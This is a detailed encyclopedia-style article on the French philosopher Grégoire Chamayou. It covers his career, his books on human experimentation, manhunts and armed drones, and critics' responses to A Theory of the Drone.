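# Grégoire Chamayou: career, books and reception

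## Who is Grégoire Chamayou, and what posts has he held?

Grégoire Chamayou (born 1976) is a French philosopher and historian of science. He works for the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), the French public body that employs full-time researchers and assigns them to university laboratories. He is best known for *Théorie du drone* (2013), published in English as *A Theory of the Drone*, a critique of killing by armed drones. The book came out while the United States was using drones to kill suspected militants in Pakistan and Yemen, and in it he attacked both the practice and the philosophers who defended it. The New York Times reviewed the English edition in its Sunday Book Review, and his American publisher, The New Press, displays the review on its page *Grégoire Chamayou*. By spring 2026 his French publisher, La fabrique, had sold translation rights in twelve languages,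 according to its *Rights List Spring 2026*.

The drone book is the third of Chamayou's four books. The first, *Les Corps vils* (2008), is a history of medical experiments on people whose lives were considered of little value, and the second is a history of manhunts. The fourth, from 2018, is about how business leaders and their allies responded to the unrest of the 1970s. He has since turned to the politics of heat, and his article *Thermal contradictions of electronic capital* (2026) is about the cooling of data centres. Librarians have some trouble classifying his books. The French defence ministry's librarians put the first under experimental medicine and gave the drone book two numbers, one for military engineering and one for the ethics of war.

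### Training and first publications

Little about his education is on public record. His entry on theses.fr, the national database of French doctoral theses, lists one thesis by him. Its subject headings include human experimentation in medicine, prisoners condemned to death, medical ethics and medical legislation. These are also the subjects of *Les Corps vils*, so the book almost certainly grew out of the thesis. He held the doctorate by September 2009, when a research institute in Berlin took him on and listed him with the title.

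The profiles of Chamayou from The New Press, Herder, Cairn.info and *Radical Philosophy* all begin with the CNRS. None of them names his school, the university that awarded his doctorate or his supervisor. Nor do they mention the agrégation, the competitive examination for recruiting French schoolteachers, which many French philosophers take early in their careers. Any confident statement on these points would need a better source.

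Chamayou's early publications show that before he was a critic of weapons, he was a scholar working where German philosophy and the history of medicine overlap. In 2007 Flammarion published *Ecrits sur le corps et l'esprit*, a paperback of Kant's writings on body and mind that Chamayou had translated, introduced and annotated. The next year he published an article in the *Revue d'histoire des sciences* on a quarrel among doctors over severed heads, the guillotine and the anatomy of consciousness after the Terror, the most violent phase of the French Revolution.

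*Les Corps vils* won the 2008 book prize of the Société française d'histoire de la médecine, the French society for the history of medicine. Chamayou's address to the society, in *Prix du livre* (2008), is the closest he came in these years to a statement of method. He said the book followed the approach of Georges Canguilhem, the French philosopher and historian of medicine and biology. Canguilhem, he said, studied old science partly out of a taste for erudition, but also because he thought historical inquiry could yield a criticism with lessons for the present.

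Chamayou calls this kind of history genealogy, which philosophers took from Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogy is a critical history of a practice or an idea that shows which conflicts and interests produced what now looks natural. Bioethicists, for instance, often ask whether scientific progress can justify a danger to "the individual". Chamayou wanted to know where this framing came from, since doctors had always experimented on certain people and spared others.

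### Berlin, 2009–2010

Chamayou was a research scholar at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin from 1 September 2009 to 31 October 2010. The dates come from the list of staff and guests in the institute's *Research Report 2010–2012*. He belonged to the historian Lorraine Daston's department, which studied how ideals such as objectivity and practices such as observation came to seem timeless. He worked on the history and philosophy of "traceability", the possibility of finding out afterwards where a person, an animal or a thing has been.

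He also directed a working group there. *Machines of Memory*, the institute's programme for the group, puts forward the hypothesis that a new kind of power has spread across the world, one that operates by recording, storing and retrieving data. The group called this power "datapower" and proposed to write its genealogy from the seventeenth century to the beginnings of computer science, covering card files and the records that farmers and officials keep on cattle.

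Kieran Aarons, who has translated Chamayou, explains in *Cartographies of Capture* (2013) how datapower differs from the surveillance Foucault described. In Foucault's model prison, someone has to look at the inmate before anyone can write a report. Datapower needs no observer, because the surroundings themselves record each movement or purchase, and an investigator can read the record later. Chamayou found an early design for such a system, which was never built, in a manuscript of 1749. In it, a French engineer and police officer named Guillauté offered Louis XV a set of huge rotating card files with a report on every inhabitant of the city.

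"Fichte's Passport", a paper Chamayou prepared for a Berlin colloquium in 2010, takes up the same question in German philosophy. J. G. Fichte had proposed a system of police passports as part of a well-ordered state, and Chamayou reads the proposal as anticipating surveillance by data. The abstract, available in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Grégoire Chamayou'*, ends with Hegel's objection that this kind of police is logically incoherent.

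The staff list is a better guide to the dates of Chamayou's stay than the institute's dates for the working group's project, 2010–2012. The list is also consistent with the workshop, which the institute announced for 15 and 16 October 2010, two weeks before his post ended. His second book, *Les Chasses à l'homme*, appeared in March 2010, in the middle of his time in Berlin, and the Max Planck Society counts it among its own publications.

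### The CNRS, and the move from Lyon to Paris

By the first half of 2013 he was at the CNRS: Aarons introduces him that year as a CNRS researcher at the École normale supérieure in Lyon. The appointment probably falls between the end of the Berlin post and that date. (The Max Planck report gives the CNRS as the employer of several other French guests, and does not do so for him.)

A CNRS researcher is a permanent civil servant employed to do research, with no compulsory teaching, whereas a French university professor belongs to one university, must teach a fixed number of hours a year and does research in the remaining time. The CNRS pays the researcher's salary and assigns the researcher to a laboratory, which it usually runs jointly with a university or a school. In the humanities, a laboratory is a group of scholars with a budget and a seminar room. When Chamayou signs as "CNRS / ENS",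 the CNRS is his employer and the ENS is where his laboratory is. The signature does not mean that he is a professor at the ENS.

Researchers can change laboratories while keeping the same employer. For example, *Marie Gaille* (2025), the curriculum vitae of another CNRS philosopher, lists her as a research director at the SPHERE laboratory for about ten years, and as a member of the République des savoirs, at the École normale supérieure in Paris, since September 2025.

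Chamayou has made a similar move, which is why online profiles of him disagree. He has worked at both the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Lyon and the separate school of the same name in Paris, known as "Ulm" after its street. In Lyon he first belonged to CERPHI, a centre for rhetoric, philosophy and the history of ideas. Cairn.info's *Grégoire Chamayou*, a profile on the French journals platform, still places him there, and its list of his books stops in 2013. He later belonged to IHRIM, an institute for the history of representations and ideas in the modern period. He is now in Paris, in the Mathesis team of the République des savoirs, a laboratory dating from 2014 that covers philosophy, literature, history and the sciences. The Collège de France's *Republic of Knowledge* lists the ENS and the CNRS as the laboratory's main parent bodies and the Collège itself as a secondary one.

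Chamayou probably moved from Lyon to Paris between 2021 and the summer of 2024. *Grégoire Chamayou*, a page on the publisher Herder's Mexican site, places him at IHRIM in Lyon and mentions a 2021 book, so it was written or revised that year or later. However, publishers tend to update an author's list of books without updating his affiliation, so he may have moved before 2021. The earliest firm evidence for Paris is a conference paper of 19 July 2024, *The birth of thermopolitics*, which he signed "CNRS ENS Ulm". His article of summer 2026 gives the same Paris affiliation. English-language book jackets that place him at "the CNRS in Paris" don't help date the move, because the CNRS has its headquarters there and the phrase could also have been used while he worked in Lyon.

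### Teacher, translator, editor

CNRS researchers may teach if they wish, and Chamayou has lectured at the Université Paris Ouest in Nanterre, according to an author's note in The Portobello Bookshop's listing for *The Ungovernable Society*. The note also says he has written for *Le Monde diplomatique*. Although *The Ungovernable Society* is his fourth book, the note names only his first two, so he probably taught there in the first half of the 2010s. It does not indicate that he held a permanent post.

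Chamayou has translated from German alongside writing his own books from the start. Besides Kant, he has translated the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz and the nineteenth-century philosopher Ernst Kapp, who understood tools as projections of human organs. In his own work, according to Aarons, Chamayou contrasts the manhunt with war as Clausewitz analysed it, a duel in which both sides risk death.

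He has also been director of Zones, a series of political books at the Paris publisher La Découverte. One Zones volume, *Du libéralisme autoritaire* (2020), brings together texts by two German jurists of the early 1930s, Carl Schmitt, who soon afterwards joined the Nazi party, and Hermann Heller, a social democrat and an opponent of Schmitt. The texts are about authoritarian liberalism, in which a strong state limits democratic pressure to protect a free-market economy. Chamayou wrote the introduction, part of which is in the *Author Archives* on the website of Contretemps, a French left-wing review. Herder also credits him with the translation. The volume is in effect a companion to his 2018 book, which has the phrase "authoritarian liberalism" in its subtitle.

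One of Chamayou's most read shorter pieces on Cairn.info is a mock manual, "Brief Advice to Lecturers-Researchers Who Wish to Succeed in Their Evaluation". It was his contribution to a dispute in early 2009, when French university staff were on strike against a government plan to change their terms of employment. The evaluation of their work was one of the disputed issues. The piece appeared in the *Revue du MAUSS*, a journal founded to oppose utilitarian thinking in the social sciences. Chamayou opens with Nietzsche's prediction of an age of merchants and then observes that the culture of merchants is above all a culture of evaluation.

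The theme was related to his scholarship. The medical historians gave him their prize in the same year, and in his thanks he played on the French word *prix*, which means both "prize" and "price". He remarked that by honouring the book they were also putting a value on it, and his book was about what happens when doctors and officials put a value on people.

### La Fabrique and the four books

Les Empêcheurs de penser en rond, an imprint of La Découverte, published *Les Corps vils*, and La Découverte reissued it in paperback in 2013, the year the drone book came out. The other three books are published by La Fabrique, a small Paris house founded in 1998 by Éric Hazan, a former surgeon. Its list is well to the left of parliamentary socialism. Jacques Rancière, the philosopher of equality, has published many books there. The economist Frédéric Lordon argues in one of his for a detailed communist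 programme, Françoise Vergès writes on feminism and colonialism, and Kristin Ross traces the idea of the commune from Paris in 1871 to present-day land occupations.

La Fabrique publishes for general readers with political commitments, and the format of Chamayou's books there suits that audience. *Théorie du drone* is seventeen centimetres tall and would fit in a coat pocket, though the last 48 of its 363 pages are notes. By 2026 La Fabrique had sold rights to the manhunt book in eight languages and to the 2018 book in seven, including Arabic, but a translation can take years to follow a sale. The English editions of his first two La Fabrique books each appeared about two years after the French, and that of the last took between two and three. *Les Corps vils*, the book on which he built his method, has no English edition, so most of his foreign readers know it only at second hand.

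| French title | Year | Publisher | English title and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Les Corps vils* | 2008 | La Découverte / Les Empêcheurs de penser en rond | none |
| *Les Chasses à l'homme* | 2010 | La Fabrique | *Manhunts: A Philosophical History* (2012) |
| *Théorie du drone* | 2013 | La Fabrique | *A Theory of the Drone* (2015) |
| *La Société ingouvernable* | 2018 | La Fabrique | *The Ungovernable Society: A Genealogy of Authoritarian Liberalism* (2021) |

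## How did a historian of medical experiments come to write about drones?

Chamayou came to write about drones through his interest in manhunts, which began with his first book, *Les Corps vils*. In its introduction, he discusses a passage in Plato's *Sophist* that groups learning with hunting because both involve getting hold of something that already exists. If science is like a hunt, he reasons, then experimenting on human beings involves a kind of manhunt, because the doctor first has to get hold of a body. His second book was a history of manhunts from ancient Greece to the present. When he began writing about armed drones in 2011, he treated them as the newest way of hunting people.

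### The worthless body

*Les Corps vils* takes its title from the Latin maxim *fiat experimentum in corpore vili*, which means "let the experiment be done on a worthless body." A *corpus vile* is a person whose life seems to count for so little that it is acceptable to perform dangerous experiments on them. In his speech to the medical historians, Chamayou quoted a plainer version from Antoine Furetière's 1690 French dictionary: people try out remedies on persons of little importance.

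His argument starts from a problem as old as Hippocrates. A doctor giving a treatment for the first time can't know whether it will cure the patient or kill them, yet medicine can't advance unless somebody takes it. Anna Durnová (2011) notes in *Faciamus experimentum in corpore vili*, a Czech review essay on the book, that some doctors tried inoculation, the forerunner of vaccination, on themselves. But Chamayou argues that doctors mostly put the danger on certain groups and spared everyone else. They justified this, more or less openly, on the grounds that the people they used were worth less, and society as a whole benefited.

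Much of the book is therefore about how doctors obtained people to experiment on. A king had the right of life and death over condemned prisoners, and he could transfer both a prisoner and that right to a doctor. The prisoner might swallow a poison while doctors watched its effects, and go free if he survived. Aarons counts six such arrangements in the book. The later ones include mass inoculation, clinics for the poor and colonial medicine, in which Robert Koch gave arsenic to Africans in internment camps while studying sleeping sickness.

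Dissection required only a dead body, and Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, recounts some of Chamayou's stranger cases of how bodies were obtained. In France, men working for the medical faculty grabbed executed prisoners while the bodies were still warm and barricaded themselves in a surgeon's shop against the constabulary. In England, some prisoners sold their own corpses in advance and spent the money on a last debauch. The guillotine's makers tested it on animals and corpses in April 1792. Chamayou thinks that with this machine, doctors went from merely bargaining for bodies to helping decide how the state would produce them.

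The experimenters treated some bodies as "worthless", but they had to assume that these bodies were by nature like valued ones, because otherwise a doctor could learn nothing about a duke's liver from a prisoner's. Chamayou concludes that nobody has a worthless body until other people make it worthless, a process he calls *avilissement*, or debasement. Philosophers contributed to this process. Fichte, for instance, reasoned that a man sentenced to death was already dead in civil law, so nothing people did to his body could violate his rights.

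Chamayou applied Canguilhem's lesson in the book, which he described as an indirect criticism of biomedical ethics through the history of medicine. He charged that bioethicists talk about "the individual" without asking which individuals doctors chose. That charge is too sweeping, at least for American bioethics. The Belmont Report, a US government commission's 1979 statement of principles for research on human subjects, included the fair selection of subjects in its principle of justice and cited the poor hospital patients who had borne the burden of research in the nineteenth century.

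Chamayou also doesn't think that asking for consent solves the problem. In 1853 Auzias-Turenne, a syphilis researcher in Paris, wanted to inoculate prostitutes in the Saint-Lazare prison with the disease. He explained that they had to agree of their own free will and also be subject to his will.

Chamayou gave his speech in the old Faculty of Medicine in Paris, and he dedicated the prize to five condemned men rather than to the great doctors who had taught there. He ended with the men's names, Aymé, Bixner, Lafourcade, Viou and Courtin. In 1851 the physiologist Claude Bernard used their livers to demonstrate that the organ makes sugar. Bernard also supervised condemned prisoners' last meals, presumably so that he would know how much of the sugar had come from food.

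In his review *A Moral History of Human Guinea Pigs* (2011; first published in French in December 2008), the philosopher Ariel Suhamy found Chamayou's book both exciting and puzzling. He thinks Plato was defining sophistry, a counterfeit of knowledge, rather than science, and that Chamayou distorts him. The dialogue supports Chamayou more than Suhamy allows. In it, a visitor from Elea puts learning in general among the arts of acquisition while practising on the definition of an angler, before he turns to the sophist.

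Suhamy's other objection is harder to answer. Chamayou writes that the experiment itself could debase its subjects, or that doctors could exploit a debasement that already existed. The doctors were culprits in the first case and accomplices in the second. Suhamy finds that most of the examples make them accomplices, but that Chamayou seems at times to accuse science itself. Aarons stresses the cases in which doctors started the debasement. The guillotine supports Aarons, as do the colonial experiment camps, which doctors created themselves. The cases of prostitutes and the poor support Suhamy, since both groups were at the bottom of society before any doctor took an interest in them. Chamayou does say that doctors never had a single position, and he sides with men like Delpech, who studied the diseases of rubber workers and used his findings to demand rules of hygiene.

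Readers have also disagreed about how close he is to Foucault. Durnová thinks Foucault was mainly interested in power over the individual, and Chamayou in how a society's conventions shape the ethics of research. Suhamy thinks Foucault looked for breaks in history, whereas Chamayou, who is closer to Marx, looks for continuities. Suhamy's comparison fits the prize speech better, because in it Chamayou describes his subject as the historical forms of a "power to experiment". But a history of continuities needs a beginning, and a book that starts in the eighteenth century can't supply one, since Furetière was already treating the practice as ordinary in 1690.

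Kant comes closest to being the book's hero, as one of the few thinkers of the time to oppose both experiments on convicts and mass inoculation. Chamayou had published an article on Kant and human experiments in 2007, under the same Latin maxim. Aphelis, an online archive on communication and technology, lists it in a bibliography compiled in 2013. The article appeared in a journal of the doctoral school at Nanterre, which suggests but doesn't prove that he wrote his thesis there.

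### Cynegetic power

"Cynegetic" comes from the Greek for hunting with dogs. In *Les Chasses à l'homme*, Chamayou uses "cynegetic power" (some English writers say "predatory power") for power that people exercise by hunting other people: tracking, chasing, capturing or killing them. He means this literally, and the historian Jean Bérard (2011), in *Predatory Power*, considers that the book's strength. The French verb *chasser* also means to drive out, so Chamayou can also treat expulsion as a kind of hunt.

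People who hunt human beings, unlike people who hunt deer, have to explain why their prey are fair game. Chamayou finds that every manhunt comes with what he calls a theory of the prey, an account of why it is right to hunt these people and not others. He repeatedly finds the same flaw in these theories, which is that their proponents implicitly recognise that the prey are human while denying it. The flaw recurs in three of his cases, although the purpose of the hunt changes.

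The first chapter of Chamayou's book, "the hunt for two-footed oxen", is about Greek slave-hunters, who wanted to acquire people. It takes its theory of the prey from Aristotle, who held that some human beings are slaves by nature and that it is just to hunt those who refuse to submit. Chamayou points out that if nature had marked these people out for slavery, nobody would have needed to chase them. The Greeks used force to resolve this difficulty in the theory. In Sparta, young citizens murdered helots, the people Sparta had enslaved, as a rite of initiation. Chamayou reads the killings as a way of reminding the helots of the absolute difference between them and their masters.

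Atlantic slavery also began with hunts to acquire slaves in Africa. European traders soon left these hunts to intermediaries, which let apologists for slavery blame Africans for it. In the Americas, masters hunted runaway slaves to recapture them, and Chamayou explains most fully how a hunt differs from a duel when he writes about masters and fugitives.

Chamayou is arguing against Hegel's story of the master and the slave, in which two people fight for recognition and both risk death. One gives in out of fear and becomes the slave, so the master is someone who has faced death and held firm. Chamayou objects that slave masters had done no such thing. Their rule began with a hunt, in which the two sides were unequal from the start and could not have changed places. The master seldom met his prey in person, because he had dogs and hired men for that. He was a master because he could put other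 people's lives at risk without risking his own. Only the slave had to choose between liberty and death, and the masters had set up that choice. Chamayou therefore rejects the idea that people who submitted had in some way wanted their slavery. Slaves may have had to free themselves, he says, but this doesn't make them responsible for their oppression.

The last of the twelve chapters is about undocumented migrants. Chamayou distinguishes their case from older attacks on foreigners, such as the one at Aigues-Mortes in 1893, when French workers tried to drive out Italian ones. The modern state, as he describes it, doesn't try to expel every illegal resident. It gives the police quotas that they can't meet through random identity checks, so they have to go out and look for people. Most migrants stay, but in fear, and a worker whom the state can deport at any time can hardly argue about wages.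 Chamayou concludes that the hunt and the labour market support each other. He ends the chapter with Eric Besson, the immigration minister responsible for these round-ups, who said in response to press attacks on President Sarkozy's son that he hated manhunts on principle.

Bérard admires the book but thinks its concept of the manhunt covers too much. He says Chamayou conflates two claims: that the manhunt is one technique of power among others, and that it is the original and still the fundamental form of domination. The book does make the second claim, since Chamayou writes that domination "presupposes a kind of manhunt". That claim fits slavery, because people had to be caught before they could be owned. It fits migrants much less well, because the police hunt them on behalf of a state that already exists and draws its power from elsewhere. When Chamayou describes capitalism as a whole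 as predatory, Bérard sees little difference between that idea and exploitation. He adds that much domination works through schooling, income or ideology, without physical force.

Bérard's objection seems right. Some of the book's unity also comes from the double meaning of *chasser*, which "manhunt" doesn't have in English. Aarons, a more sympathetic reader, has a narrower complaint, that Chamayou says too little about witch hunts. He contrasts the book with the work of the feminist historian Silvia Federici, who sees the witch hunts as a war on women and on their control over sexuality and childbearing. Chamayou treats them mainly as a sequel to the hunting of heretics.

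Steven Rendall made the English translation, *Manhunts*, for Princeton University Press.

### From the manhunt to the drone

The 2010 book already has a passage on the "war on terror". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush announced an "international manhunt". Chamayou remarks that imperial war had turned into the pursuit of criminals. La Vie des idées' *An Ideology of the Drone*, a critical review of his later book, treats this passage as the link between the two. His chapter on the conquest of the Americas also anticipates the later book. Cicero had called the pirate the common enemy of all, to whom nobody owed the duties of war. Chamayou argues that apologists for the conquest extended this idea to whole peoples. American leaders now apply it to "outlaw" regimes and their chiefs, whom they pick off one at a time.

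But *Manhunts* doesn't address drone warfare or targeted killing, as the geographer Derek Gregory noted on his blog Geographical Imaginations in 2013. Chamayou made the connection in the year or so after the book came out. In February 2011 he gave a lecture in New York, "Hunter vs. Hunted", built around film clips. On 2 May American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. The next day the newspaper *Libération* published a piece by Chamayou with a title describing the manhunt as a new doctrine of war, according to a footnote in La Vie des idées (2014). *The manhunt doctrine* (Chamayou 2011), translated into English by Shane Lillis, followed in the September/October issue of *Radical Philosophy*. It is probably an expanded version of the *Libération* piece, since the titles nearly match and its first paragraph discusses President Obama's statement on bin Laden's death that "justice has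 been done".

*The manhunt doctrine* shows that Chamayou had by then been reading the American military's literature on manhunting. Donald Rumsfeld, Bush's defence secretary, had asked in 2002 how to organise his department for manhunts. In 2009 a report from the Joint Special Operations University proposed making manhunts a foundation of national strategy. Chamayou's most striking find is a 2005 thesis by three students at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. They explain that in combat each side has to confront the other to win, whereas in a manhunt the pursuer wins by confronting and the fugitive wins by evading. This is very close to the distinction that Chamayou had drawn against Hegel. His concept of cynegetic power was a good description of what these officers were planning, whether or not it holds as a theory of all domination.

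He then works out what happens to the laws of war when an army hunts. Soldiers in a battle know where the enemy is and try to stop him, while hunters must first find him by mapping his friends and relatives. A fugitive's best protection is a border, so the hunters claim a right to cross it. Chamayou compares this to an old rule of English common law that let people chase foxes and badgers over a neighbour's land because killing them was useful to the public. The battlefield shrinks to one person's body but extends to wherever that person goes. Chamayou also objects that the hunters kill people for what they might do, inflicting a certain death in response to a danger that was only a probability.

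Chamayou introduces the drone at this point as a way to hunt without being in danger, a problem the slave master had solved with dogs. He calls it the robotic heir of the dog of war, and notes that one of the celebrated heroes of the bin Laden raid was a real dog, a Belgian Malinois named Cairo. In a footnote, he says he is preparing a book on the subject, *Théorie du drone*, for 2012. It was published in April 2013.

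This is the closest the article comes to explaining why he turned to military technology. He presents the drone as the "emblem" of a kind of war he was already studying, and refers readers to *Les Chasses à l'homme* for the concept. His translations suggest the turn was less sudden than the titles of his books make it look. He published translations of Clausewitz on the principles of strategy in 2006 and of Kapp's philosophy of technology in 2007, both before *Les Corps vils*.

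The link from the experiments to the drone comes more from Chamayou's commentators than from Chamayou himself. Gregory treats the drone book as a direct descendant of *Manhunts*. Aarons goes back further and finds the theme of violent capture in all of Chamayou's work. Doctors capture bodies, hunters capture slaves, and drone operators use stored data to locate their prey, which ties in Chamayou's research on traceability in Berlin. Aarons's reading is persuasive for the first two books but fits the drone less well, because a drone doesn't capture anyone. *Télérama* made this point in the headline of its May 2013 interview with Chamayou, "Un drone, ça ne fait pas de prisonniers" ("A drone doesn't take prisoners").

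The distribution of danger is a better link, and Chamayou describes it in his own words each time. In the prize speech, he describes doctors who shifted the risks of research onto people of low standing. He then defines the slave master by the power to risk other people's lives without risking his own, and in the article on manhunts he writes of a hunter whose life the drone protects absolutely.

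## What does "A Theory of the Drone" argue, and how have critics answered?

*Théorie du drone* begins with a transcript of an American drone crew in Nevada watching three vehicles on a mountain road in Afghanistan. A colleague reports a child beside one of them. The camera operator doubts it, given the hour, and the pilot asks why people are so quick to mention children and not weapons. When the passengers stop to pray, another crew member takes it as a sign that they are plotting something. The attack comes three and a half hours after the transcript's first entry. The crew make out women, and a child waving a flag, only after the attack.

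Chamayou dates this to the night of 20 February 2010, while the official date is 21 February. The dates differ because his transcript's time stamps start at 00:45 GMT, when it was early morning on the 21st in Afghanistan and still the afternoon of the 20th in Nevada. He gives no death toll in this prelude. In *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), a statement on the military's media service DVIDS, the American command put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Two Army helicopters fired on the convoy, as Chamayou notes in brackets. The drone crew followed the vehicles and reported what they thought they saw.

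The official inquiry found that the crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless. It also blamed command posts in Afghanistan for failing to analyse the situation. Derek Gregory, who wrote a long commentary on Chamayou's book, went through the inquiry's file of more than 2,000 pages for *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, an essay on his blog. He concludes that troops on the ground had already begun to treat the convoy as a threat, and that the drone crew joined in and made matters worse. He says that critics who rely on the transcript put too much of the blame on the crew. The Pentagon had released the file in May 2011, so Chamayou could have used it.

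In *Géographies du drone*, the French version of a 2014 article, Gregory objects more generally that many critics focus on the aircraft and overlook the military violence that it helps to organise. He calls this an error of both analysis and politics. Keeping one patrol of four aircraft in the air takes 192 people. Drones released only 5 or 6 per cent of the coalition's bombs and missiles in Afghanistan between 2009 and 2011, but their cameras guided many strikes by other aircraft.

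### A weapon or a policy?

In the introduction, Chamayou explains his narrow focus on the armed drone by citing the philosopher Simone Weil, who advised people studying war to look less at its aims than at its means. On this view, a weapon shapes what its owners do with it. Chamayou therefore analyses the drone to see what kind of violence it tends to produce. He also says he wants to supply arguments to opponents of American policy.

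Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who taught ethics and the law of war to French officer cadets, rejects this approach in his critique for La Vie des idées. He says Chamayou writes about the CIA's targeted killings but blames the aircraft used for them. He argues that governments can also kill specific people with commandos, missiles or poison, and that they mostly use drones for surveillance. He compares the title to calling a book on Russian cyber attacks "A Theory of the Computer".

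The objection is a fair criticism of the title, but it doesn't refute Weil's point that means shape ends. Jeangène Vilmer offered Britain as a counterexample because it had armed drones but had not copied the American killings. In August 2015, less than a year after his review appeared in English, a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where Parliament had not authorised military action. France, which he praised for buying unarmed drones, later armed them and carried out its first drone strike in Mali in 2019. Neither country adopted anything like the CIA's campaign in Pakistan, but both moved in the direction one would expect from Chamayou's method.

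### From combat to hunting

Chamayou's argument about hunting starts from a remark by David Deptula, an American air force officer, that unmanned aircraft let a country project power without projecting vulnerability. Every gun or missile puts some distance between the weapon and its target, but a drone also puts thousands of kilometres between the operator and the weapon, so the operator can't die while killing. Chamayou argues that combat requires two sides that can hurt each other. When only one can, he concludes, combat has become a campaign of slaughter, a modern form of the manhunts in his earlier book.

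Chamayou sees the geography of hunting in the "kill box", a block of space that commanders open for a limited time, where aircraft may fire without further clearance. He imagines boxes the size of a room, opening anywhere in the world around one wanted person. In *Drones and the New Ethics* (2015), the political scientist Neve Gordon spells out an implication, that officials use the weapon's supposed precision to justify killing suspects at home, far from any battlefield. In *Theory of the drone 4*, Gregory is less sure that the kill box is the right model. The kill box descends from the target boxes of the Vietnam War, and over Waziristan, in north-west Pakistan, American drones kept to a few zones that the Pakistani state had tacitly accepted.

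Jeangène Vilmer objects to Chamayou's comparison of drone strikes to hunting. He says a hunter picks an animal at random, whereas a drone crew's target is supposed to be someone who has attacked people or plans to. He complains that Chamayou hardly mentions what the Taliban and al-Qaeda had done, and so makes them seem as innocent as Bambi's mother. He is right about the omission, which makes the strikes look unprovoked. But Chamayou defines hunting by pursuit, so his comparison doesn't depend on the target being innocent.

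Jeangène Vilmer also points out that people have always tried to kill from a safe distance, with javelins, catapults and artillery. Chamayou answers that the drone takes this old tendency to its limit, since the danger to its operator is zero rather than small. That holds only while the enemy can't hit back, as Chamayou accepts in *Theorizing the Drone* (2015), a set of chapters from the English edition. Drones need control of the air, and without it, in Deptula's words, most would "start falling from the sky like rain". They also need secure signals, but Iraqi insurgents intercepted their video with software that cost $26.

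Chamayou also predicted that drones would spread because they are cheap. Jeangène Vilmer therefore goes too far when he says that Chamayou's approach works only if the Americans alone have armed drones, though he is right that the book contains little about Chinese or Iranian ones.

In Ukraine, both armies have flown drones in huge numbers since Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022. Many operators work near the front, where the other side tries to find and kill them, so Chamayou's claim that the operator is beyond reach fails there. His description of pursuit still fits, because small drones chase individual soldiers across fields and into trenches. He had treated invulnerability and hunting as parts of one thing, but in Ukraine operators hunt without being invulnerable.

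Many of the drones used in Ukraine also don't fit Chamayou's contrast between the drone and the kamikaze. He traces both to the 1930s, when the television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin read that Japan was training suicide pilots. Zworykin proposed a radio-controlled torpedo with an "electric eye" that could hit a target as well as a suicide pilot could, without killing a pilot. For Chamayou, the kamikaze uses his body as a weapon and dies in his only attack, while the drone has no one on board and can fire repeatedly. Many of the drones in Ukraine explode on impact, so they can attack only once, as a kamikaze does, but their operators survive.

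### The licence to kill

Killing is normally a crime, but soldiers are permitted to kill in war. Chamayou argues that each soldier has this permission because the enemy may kill him too. If one side runs no risk, he thinks this justification no longer holds and the killing looks more like an execution. He draws on Michael Walzer, the American philosopher of just war, who wrote during the Kosovo war of 1999 that those who kill should be prepared to die.

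This is the most original argument in the book and also one of the most open to objection. The laws of war don't make a soldier's right to kill depend on personal danger. An artillery crew may shell enemy soldiers who can't reach them, and a sniper may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep. Walzer himself doesn't draw Chamayou's conclusion. As Jeangène Vilmer notes, Walzer accepts targeted killing by drone under tight constraints, though he warns that people with such good technology are tempted to relax the criteria. Chamayou can reply that the law took shape when armies faced each other's fire, even if not every soldier did. That is a reason to ask whether the law still makes sense, but it doesn't show that drone operators lack its protection.

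In *Danse macabre*, another post on his blog, Gregory asks at what distance killing becomes acceptable if it is wrong from 7,000 miles away. Elliott Prasse-Freeman raises a different objection, from the left, in *Droning On*, his review of the English edition for The New Inquiry. He says that the promised theory of the drone has become "a theory of the noble soldier", more concerned with military honour than with the people under attack. Jeangène Vilmer also detects nostalgia for old-fashioned war. That charge fits some of Chamayou's language about courage and sacrifice, but his argument doesn't depend on nostalgia, since he is holding armies to a standard they claim for themselves.

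Chamayou returns to the subject of danger in his chapter on the operators' minds. He thinks that frequent newspaper reports of combat trauma among drone crews helped the public see them as real soldiers. He cites Hugo Ortega, a military psychologist who tested crews and found practically no post-traumatic stress disorder, but a good deal of strain from shift work and boredom. Chamayou adds that psychiatrists defined the disorder around threats to a person's life or body, usually the patient's own, so they were unlikely to diagnose it in people who had killed in safety. He suggests studying drone crews for a different condition, the stress of having harmed others. The American diagnostic manual changed a month after his book appeared, and it now counts work-related exposure to trauma through a screen.

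### What precision means

American officials defended drones above all as precise. Chamayou asks separately whether the missile lands where the crew aim it, how far from that point it kills, and whether they should have been aiming there. According to Gregory's *Theory of the drone 12*, half of all Hellfire missiles, the drone's usual weapon, should land within about three to seven metres of the aiming point. The missile kills people up to 15 metres away and wounds them up to 20. Even a perfect shot at one man therefore kills everyone in an area of about 700 square metres, compared with about 28 for a hand grenade, which has a lethal radius of three metres.

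Jeangène Vilmer answers that nobody would send infantry with grenades into Pakistan. He says the real alternatives are the Tomahawk cruise missile, with a lethal radius of about 30 metres, and the laser-guided GBU-12 bomb, with a radius of about 200 metres. He seems to have confused feet with metres in the second figure, since Gregory reports a casualty radius of 200 to 300 feet for the same bomb. These figures compare munitions and are little help in judging drones as such, because the Reaper, the larger American drone, carries the GBU-12 too, and helicopters fire Hellfires. The figures also date quickly. A Gulf News review of the book, *Drone Theory*, mentions a smaller missile that can kill someone and spare the people in the next room.

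It is harder to establish whether the crew have the right target. In a "personality strike" they know the target's name. In a "signature strike" they don't, and fire because someone's behaviour matches a pattern that analysts associate with militants. Analysts build a "pattern of life" by recording where a person goes and whom he meets or telephones. Chamayou objects that they can count these contacts without knowing what they are about, so they may not be able to tell whether a man who often rings an insurgent is his comrade, his cousin or his grocer.

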